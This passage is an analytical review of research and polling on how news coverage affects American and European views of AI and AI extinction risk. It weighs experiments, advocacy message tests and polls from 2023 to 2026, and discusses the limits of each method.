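If the press shaped opinion strongly, people with different media habits should hold different views of AI. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in a national panel of American adults. They asked whether scientists in a field were competent and trustworthy, whether their work had unintended consequences, and ten similar questions. Respondents rated AI scientists worse than climate scientists or scientists in general, especially on unintended consequences.

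Media habits and political ideology together explained 49 percent of the variation in views of climate science, but only 17 percent for AI science in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025. The researchers recorded media habits in March 2023, so this data was two years old by 2025. Its age probably doesn't explain the drop, because the same data predicted views of science in general slightly better in 2025 than in 2024.

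People who used more centrist news and social media had slightly better opinions of AI scientists, the opposite of what one would expect if increasingly negative coverage were turning readers against them. But this is only a correlation, and people who already trust scientists may choose mainstream news, which could hide a negative effect of the coverage. The questions were also about scientists, and a person can trust AI researchers while fearing what they build, or believe their warnings because of that trust.

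### Good and bad news about workplace robots

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who reads what. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,151 working-age Germans each read one short invented newspaper article about robots that work alongside people in factories. The article was either positive or negative and concerned safety, job security or workers' autonomy.

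Whether the article was positive or negative explained about 38 percent of the variation in readers' ratings of the article itself, but only 5 percent of the variation in their views of factory robots. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who read a positive article rated the robots' benefits 2 points higher and their overall value about 3 points higher.

Even these small differences may overstate the effect of framing. One article said that serious injuries would fall by 30 percent, while its counterpart said they would rise by 30 percent. A reader who becomes more worried after reading the second is responding reasonably to a different factual claim.

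The results on risk are harder to interpret. The researchers report that negative articles raised perceived risk, but the average they give is lower after negative articles (55.8) than after positive ones (61.4). They probably scored the answers as safety and labelled them as risk. The tables also show negative coefficients for risk with positive test statistics, although the two should have the same sign. These inconsistencies cast doubt on the study's main conclusion, that negative articles make people who see high risks give less weight to benefits. If the researchers reversed some signs but not others, the true pattern could be the opposite.

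### Tests by people who want to persuade

Research by advocates tests messages about catastrophe more directly. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, want to mobilise the public behind rules for AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

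This method, called maximum difference scaling, only ranks messages against one another. The lowest-ranked message could still be persuasive, and the study had no control group to test whether any of the 18 messages was. The researchers also chose just three messages for each theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the mental health theme, so a better-written message about extinction might have changed the extinction theme's ranking too. Respondents said what would move them to act, but the researchers did not check whether they acted.

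The test also treated extinction and weapons of mass destruction as separate themes, and messages about the weapons, which also concern mass death, got a moderate response. This suggests that talk of extinction is a weak way to mobilise people, but not that people ignore every kind of AI catastrophe. The result is more credible because the researchers take existential risk seriously and would presumably have been glad to find that warning about it works.

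*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that a longer argument can have a larger effect. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk on the case for extinction risk, then answered objections from a moderator and questions from the audience. Among people surveyed both before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

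These numbers are weak evidence about the wider public. People chose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only 89 of about 180 completed both surveys. Some may have given the answers they thought were expected. Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, also wrote the study. The difference between newcomers and experts is plausible, though, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again.

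### Polls before and after September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed offered a natural test of agenda-setting. Polls published within weeks showed widespread concern. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) both reported that most Americans saw such a danger, with the second saying that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about human survival.

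It is tempting to compare these figures with earlier ones and conclude that fear had soared, but the questions differed.

| Date | What the poll asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| September 2026 | Risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% see a risk |
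| September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The June figure comes from YouGov (2025) and the October one from a Yahoo News survey described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). People more readily agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race, so some of the rise down the table comes from the wording. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll, but its headline overstates the result, since people can see a risk without being terrified of it.

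Repeated poll questions are a better guide to the effect of coverage. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This suggests that the September coverage did not make people more negative about AI in general, though the question was not about catastrophe.

YouGov has the longest-running survey question about AI ending the human race. In early April 2023, days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) found that 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned. That share was 43 percent in November (YouGov, 2023) and 36 percent in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent again in June. Concern therefore fell for more than a year while there was still far more AI news than before ChatGPT.

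In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared new answers with those from 2023. Concern had risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. A comparison over three years can't show how much of the liberals' increase came from the September warnings. Some of it may predate them, since Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) had already found growing worry among young adults in June.

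The amount of coverage alone probably doesn't explain the political gap. Conservatives very likely saw the story, since Fox News covered Coxon too. Before 2025, right-leaning American outlets gave existential risk a slightly larger share of their articles about AI's harms than left-leaning ones did. A likelier explanation is that people judged the warnings partly by who was repeating them. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a pause, while President Trump opposed slowing down. This split may be recent, because Walter and colleagues found that views of AI science were barely divided by ideology in February 2025.

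Two other polls from that month were consistent with these results. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

None of this properly tests agenda-setting, which concerns the problems people consider important, not how worried they are when a pollster brings one up. In a five-country survey from June 2025 that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Repeating that ranking in late September 2026 would have shown whether AI had moved up.

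The nearest substitute is an AP-NORC poll from that month. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. But respondents could call several goals important, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) add that 64 percent thought AI was moving too fast, but without an earlier figure for comparison, this can't show whether the coverage had any effect.

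Britain in 2023 is a better example of agenda-setting. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a sudden 10-point rise in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival, a question YouGov had asked for six years. The poll followed the extinction statement and rapid growth in AI news. Because respondents picked top threats, it measured priorities more directly than a question about concern would. The timing fits agenda-setting, but many Britons had also just tried ChatGPT, and the poll can't separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of seeing what the software could do.

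Nobody can compare the September 2026 polls with the volume of coverage that month without a count of articles. McCombs and Shaw made a similar comparison in 1968, between voters' answers and the news.

### Why the effects do not add up

The experiments and the polls seem to conflict. In the headline experiments, reading five short items raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If every set of five had the same effect and the effects never wore off, 16 sets, or 80 items, would move someone from the bottom of the scale to the top. Many Americans must have seen more headlines than that between 2023 and late 2024, yet YouGov's figure for concern fell by 10 points.

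Either the effect of coverage fades quickly, the first few headlines produce most of it, or other news counteracts it. The Harvard survey fits the second explanation, because newcomers' views changed most. So does the Dutch study, in which coverage made people aware of ChatGPT but did not measurably change their opinion of it. Hou and colleagues' experiment on human-like wording leaves all three explanations open, because it measured only immediate reactions.

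The Dutch study and the experiments also measured different things. The experiments compared people who had just read about a subject with people who had not, while the Dutch study compared people whose newspapers differed slightly in tone. A warning that appears in every newspaper could change opinion nationwide without making one paper's readers differ from another's. The Dutch method would miss this effect. A poll would detect it but could not prove that the newspapers caused it.

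A longer experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign participants to receive either real articles about extinction or articles on another subject for several weeks, then question both groups again a month after the last article. They should ask participants to rank AI against other problems as well as rate their concern, which would also test whether worry about extinction lowers the priority people give to near-term harms.
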